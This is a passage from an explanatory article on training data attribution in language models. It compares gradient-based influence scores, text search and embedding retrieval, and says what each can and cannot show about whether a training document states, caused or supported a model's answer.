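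A better test would compare the effects of training on the documents at each model size. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a training step on an annotated supporting sentence has 58% of the effect of a step on text that TrackStar retrieves. If that share were much lower for smaller models, that would suggest larger models learn more from supporting text. If the share stayed the same while MRR rose, the improvement would be mainly in the rankings.

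No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison on larger open models. The closest is *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), which compares 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models from three families. Methods that use different kinds of information, such as gradients and shared words, ranked the training data quite differently, and their agreement varied little with the model's family or size. Schoenegger and Roth did not measure whether the top-ranked documents stated a fact, so their result does not contradict the trend, but it gives no sign that gradient-based rankings become more like word-search rankings as models grow.

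Sindlinger and colleagues found that results for grammar changed with scale in small models. For sentences that test words such as "himself" and "herself", larger-scale training brought up more examples of related grammatical structures. They found facts much harder to isolate.

Research on what models remember suggests that size and familiarity should be considered together. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recall scholarly references and fitted an S-shaped curve, which we can write as

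recall = σ(a + b log N + c log f)

where N is the number of parameters, f is how often the topic appears in the training data, and a, b and c are constants. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The curve accounts for about 60% of the variation in recall among 16 models. It is flat at the bottom, where models invent references, and flat again at the top, where recall levels off.

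In this formula, more parameters can make up for fewer mentions. If b and c were equal, a model with ten times as many parameters would recall a topic equally well from a tenth of the mentions. If support among the top-ranked documents also depends on how well the model knows a fact, support would peak at rarer facts in a larger model than in the 8-billion-parameter model, and more of the common facts would reach the range where support falls. The average gap could therefore narrow or widen with size, depending on which facts researchers test.

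## What a list of influential documents can and cannot show

Which documents rank highest depends on the model, how common the fact is, and how researchers compute the score. Readers usually want to conclude something more definite about a document: that it states the fact, that another training step on it would make the answer more likely, that the model would not have answered correctly without it, or that the model used it when answering. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and a gradient-based score alone establishes none of them.

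### Four claims about a document

The claims can come apart, as these invented examples show:

| Document | Does it state the fact? | Would another training step on it help? | Would the model have failed without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of a hundred reviews that call an album punk rock | Yes | Hardly | No |
| An interview about the band's punk roots that never mentions the album | No | Yes | Probably not |
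| The only page that gives a minor composer's birthplace, which the model has learned well | Yes | Hardly | Yes |

Whether a document states the fact depends only on its text, so the answer would be the same if the document had never been in the training data. To find out, someone has to read the document or run an entailment model whose error rate they know.

A tail-patch test on a particular document can settle whether another training step on it would help the finished model. An average over many documents can't settle this for any one of them. TrackStar's passages from C4 had a large effect on average, but they included the podcast advertisement that ranked first for the Cadillac query. TrackStar's scores can't replace the test either, because it scales every gradient to unit length, so the scores no longer indicate how large the change would be.

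Researchers can show that the model would have failed without a document only by training it without that document. This takes a lot of computing even for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one training processor) to check its attribution results by retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues' whole project took 1,730 GPU-hours, and they had enough computing time for only one training run per condition.

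One training run is not enough to establish which facts a model lost because the supporting sentences were removed. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed those sentences from Wikipedia, the resulting model lost 261 facts that the full model knew, but the total number it knew fell by only about 103. It must therefore have gained about 158 facts that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to weaker competition between answers. For example, with most sentences about Warsaw gone, the model can pick "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. But two training runs also differ by chance, and if chance produced some of the gains, it probably produced some of the losses too.

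Researchers also need to check that the removal worked. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, the "non-transfer score" was still 30.1% after the researchers removed the Persian sentences that named both a fact's subject and its object. Removing every sentence that named the subject lowered it to 24.4%, close to the English base model's 24.1%. Without that comparison, they could have mistaken a fact that was still in the training text for one the model had inferred.

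The hardest claim to test is that the model drew on a document when answering. If the document is in the prompt, researchers can intervene by deleting or changing it and asking again. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to end each answer with a line naming the supplied information the answer depends on, or "none" if the model answered from its own knowledge. The labels for this training come from interventions.

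When a model answers, it uses only the prompt and its parameters, which mix together the effects of millions of documents, so no individual training document can be deleted at that stage. The model also computes no gradients while answering, so a gradient-based score does not describe a step in producing the answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that influence methods "may better reflect the model's reasoning" than search engines do, but their tail-patch tests support a narrower conclusion about the effect of more training.

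*Cite Pretrain* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by training the model on each fact together with an identifier for its source document, so that the model can name the document when it answers. The paper treats a reproduced identifier as evidence both that the document supports the answer and that the model got the answer from it. The identifier shows that the model has linked the fact to a document, but if other documents state the same fact, it doesn't show which one the model learned it from.

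### Tracing wrong answers

Influence scores are most useful when a model's answer is wrong. Often no training document states the wrong answer, so a search for a source finds nothing, but an influence ranking may still find text that made the model more likely to give that answer.

The best evidence comes from the wrong answers that Chang and colleagues traced with TrackStar. For 28.5% of these answers, or about 454, the top ten C4 passages included some that supported the answer, about two and a half on average.

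Reading these passages shows that some of the answers marked wrong are defensible. When the model called Ricky Gervais an actor instead of a comedian, the top-ranked passage was a fan's blog post that describes him as both. The answer key is wrong to accept only one of his occupations.

The model answered "United Kingdom" to the ambiguous query about Victoria Park, while the dataset's answer is Australia. The top-ranked passage describes an 86-hectare park in London's East End that opened to the public in 1845, so the model's answer is as defensible as the dataset's.

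The faulty query about the country of "City" has no clearly right answer. The model answered the United States, and the top-ranked passage gives the postcode of a place in Louisiana called Many. The entailment model classified the passage as supporting this answer, presumably because it begins "Many city is located in Louisiana State".

Supporting passages therefore help an investigator decide whether the model made a mistake. The Gervais question needs more accepted answers in the answer key, while the Victoria Park question needs clearer wording. The training text needs correcting only if a page states something false. Chang and colleagues don't say how many of the supported answers were correct, so the 28.5% shouldn't be read as the share of errors that came from false pages or as the share of answers that were actually correct.

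For the other 71.5%, the many partial matches suggest that the model was guessing from part of the information. Common words also match by chance, so an investigator should check how often partial matches appear in a list of random passages before accepting this explanation for a particular error.

A comparison between the wrong answer and the right one can narrow the list. Sindlinger and colleagues rank documents by an *influence contrast*, which is a document's score for the correct answer minus its score for an incorrect one. Someone tracing an error can reverse the subtraction:

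Δ(z) = I(z, wrong answer) − I(z, correct answer)

A large positive value means that document z favours the wrong answer in particular. With invented scores for the query about the language of "Présent", which the model answered with English instead of French, the calculation looks like this:

| Page | Score for "English" | Score for "French" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the query's template for another title | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
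| Repeats that an entry is available only in English | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Describes *Présent* as a French newspaper | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.25 |

The page that shares the template has the highest score for "English", but it helps both answers almost equally, so it explains little about why the model chose the wrong one. Ranking pages by the difference between their scores for the two answers puts the repetitive page first.

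The method requires the correct answer, which someone investigating a known error usually has, but it may not change the ranking much in practice. When Sindlinger and colleagues used it to trace correct answers, the ranking for facts was fairly close to the one based on the correct answer alone. With the best method, at most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities in one corpus and 26% in the other. The contrast with a wrong answer was essential for some kinds of grammar, such as the choice between "himself" and "herself".

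### Matching the method to the purpose

The best way to find a source for a claim is to search the training text and then check that the documents found state the claim. Text search also needs so little compute that it can cover an entire modern training set. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

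The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur in the training data. It keeps those least likely to occur by chance, about 23 for an answer of average length, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents with BM25. The search takes about 4.5 seconds. The index fits on 40 terabytes of disks, or less than 9 bytes per token, whereas TrackStar's index for C4 needs about 540 bytes per token.

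One of the paper's examples is the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool shows training documents that contain the same words, usually with a link to the original web page so that a user can judge the source. The user has to do this because a page could quote a claim to deny it. When a language model rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, the first document for each answer averaged only 1.82.

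Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or even as supporting evidence or citations. Elsewhere, they justify word matching by assuming that documents that share words with an answer are likely to have influenced it. They don't test this assumption, and in most of the fine-tuning experiments, removing the documents retrieved by BM25 had only a small effect.

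A search by meaning has the same limitation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues present Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They designed the model so that people can trace its outputs to recognisable concepts, and it also offers what they call training data attribution. A separate embedding model has converted each of about 11 billion pieces of training text into a list of 1,024 numbers. The system converts Steerling's internal representation of an output into the same format and retrieves the pieces of text with the nearest lists.

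Steerling's concept scores come directly from the calculation that produces the output, but its links to training data do not. Madsen and colleagues call the retrieval "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They report that the index finds a piece of text among its own ten nearest neighbours 96.8% of the time. This result shows that the search works, but not that the retrieved text affected the output. A user who sees only the label "training data attribution" could easily assume that it did.

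Gradient-based scores are better suited to looking for possible causes of an error. They can suggest documents that share no rare words with the query, which a text search would probably miss. Researchers should still run a removal test, with matched controls and several training runs, before they say that a document or group of documents caused the error. Even that evidence is limited when the model can learn the same thing from other documents.

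Presenting an influential page as a citation misleads the reader. For the claim that the Munich Symphony Orchestra is from Germany, the citation would lead to a recording by an orchestra from Amsterdam. A careful reader would notice, but many readers don't check. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) cites research that found users put too much trust in answers with citations, even when the citations are random.

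According to Silvello, a scholarly citation lets readers verify a claim, credits the people whose work contributed, and records where the information came from. Readers can't verify a claim using an influential page that doesn't state it. Giving credit by influence is also a problem when many pages state the same fact, because each page then has almost no influence of its own and its author would receive almost no credit. Silvello concludes that existing attribution methods produce nothing that resembles a citation.

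The opposite mistake is to present a page that supports a response as its cause. *DataDignity*, by Li and colleagues, ranks documents as possible sources of a response. It describes a high rank as evidence of support and "not a definitive causal claim", and it offers the method as an aid to human reviewers, not as a way to assign legal responsibility. If a developer deletes a page because it states a fact, the retrained model may still output that fact.

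Sindlinger and colleagues warn that developers who trust influence scores too much could pay the wrong people for their data, blame harmless documents or delete text that the model needs.

### How far the methods agree

The choice of method would matter less if different methods gave similar rankings. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, outside embedding models and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven base models, with up to 8 billion parameters, separately on five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, programming, reading comprehension and the factual task from *DATE-LM*. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random training documents.

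One measure was the rank correlation between two methods' full lists. For another, the researchers took 2,000 random pairs of documents for each query. They tested how well the difference in one method's scores for each pair predicted which document the other method ranked higher, which guessing would get right half the time.

The predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only when both methods belonged to the same family. Across families, only pairs of a word-overlap method and an embedding model exceeded 65%. The rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based methods was negligible.

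Even methods in the same family did not always produce similar lists. Gradient similarity and a method that also uses the Hessian had a negligible rank correlation, but the results of each predicted those of the other well. Schoenegger and Roth take this as agreement about the relative importance of individual documents. Another explanation is possible because the test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. Two methods that ranked documents in exactly opposite orders would therefore predict each other perfectly. High predictability shows that two rankings are related, but they could still differ on which documents helped.

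To see what the methods agree on, the researchers examined 60 examples from Olmo 3, comparing the five documents that each of two methods ranked as most similar to a given document. In mathematics and programming, methods tended to agree when examples had the same structure, such as a solution broken into steps. In reading comprehension and the factual task, they more often agreed on the type of question or answer. Many examples shared words because they contained repeated instructions and stock descriptions of an imaginary user, and BM25 often selected documents because of these shared words.

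On the factual task, raw gradients and BM25 shared at most one of the five documents each chose for an example. Most of the documents that either method chose had an answer of the same type as the original. Raw gradients and an embedding model shared up to four of five.

The study does not show which method is right, because it never retrains a model without the chosen documents. It also compares rankings of random documents, most of which probably have little to do with the query. But it gives a good reason not to use BM25 to shortlist documents for a gradient-based method, since the shortlist could leave out many documents the method would rank highest. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing the shortlisting and ranking methods from the same family. They also warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and publish only the list that supports their claim.

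### What to report with a list

A report of top-ranked documents should give readers enough information to judge what the list means:

- Which checkpoint the gradients come from, since a document that helped early in training may score close to zero at the end.
- Which loss the researchers used, which tokens it covered, and whether the query contained the correct answer or the model's own.
- How they normalised the gradients. Raw gradients favour long documents, while scaling to unit length can favour short fragments.
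- Which pool of candidate documents they ranked, since a small pool can make a method look far better than it is, as it did for TRAK.
- What share of the listed documents support the fact, and who or what judged them. This differs from the share of queries with at least one supporting document, which was four times as large for the wrong answers described above.
- How BM25 performs on the same queries and documents, both at finding support and at changing the answer's probability.
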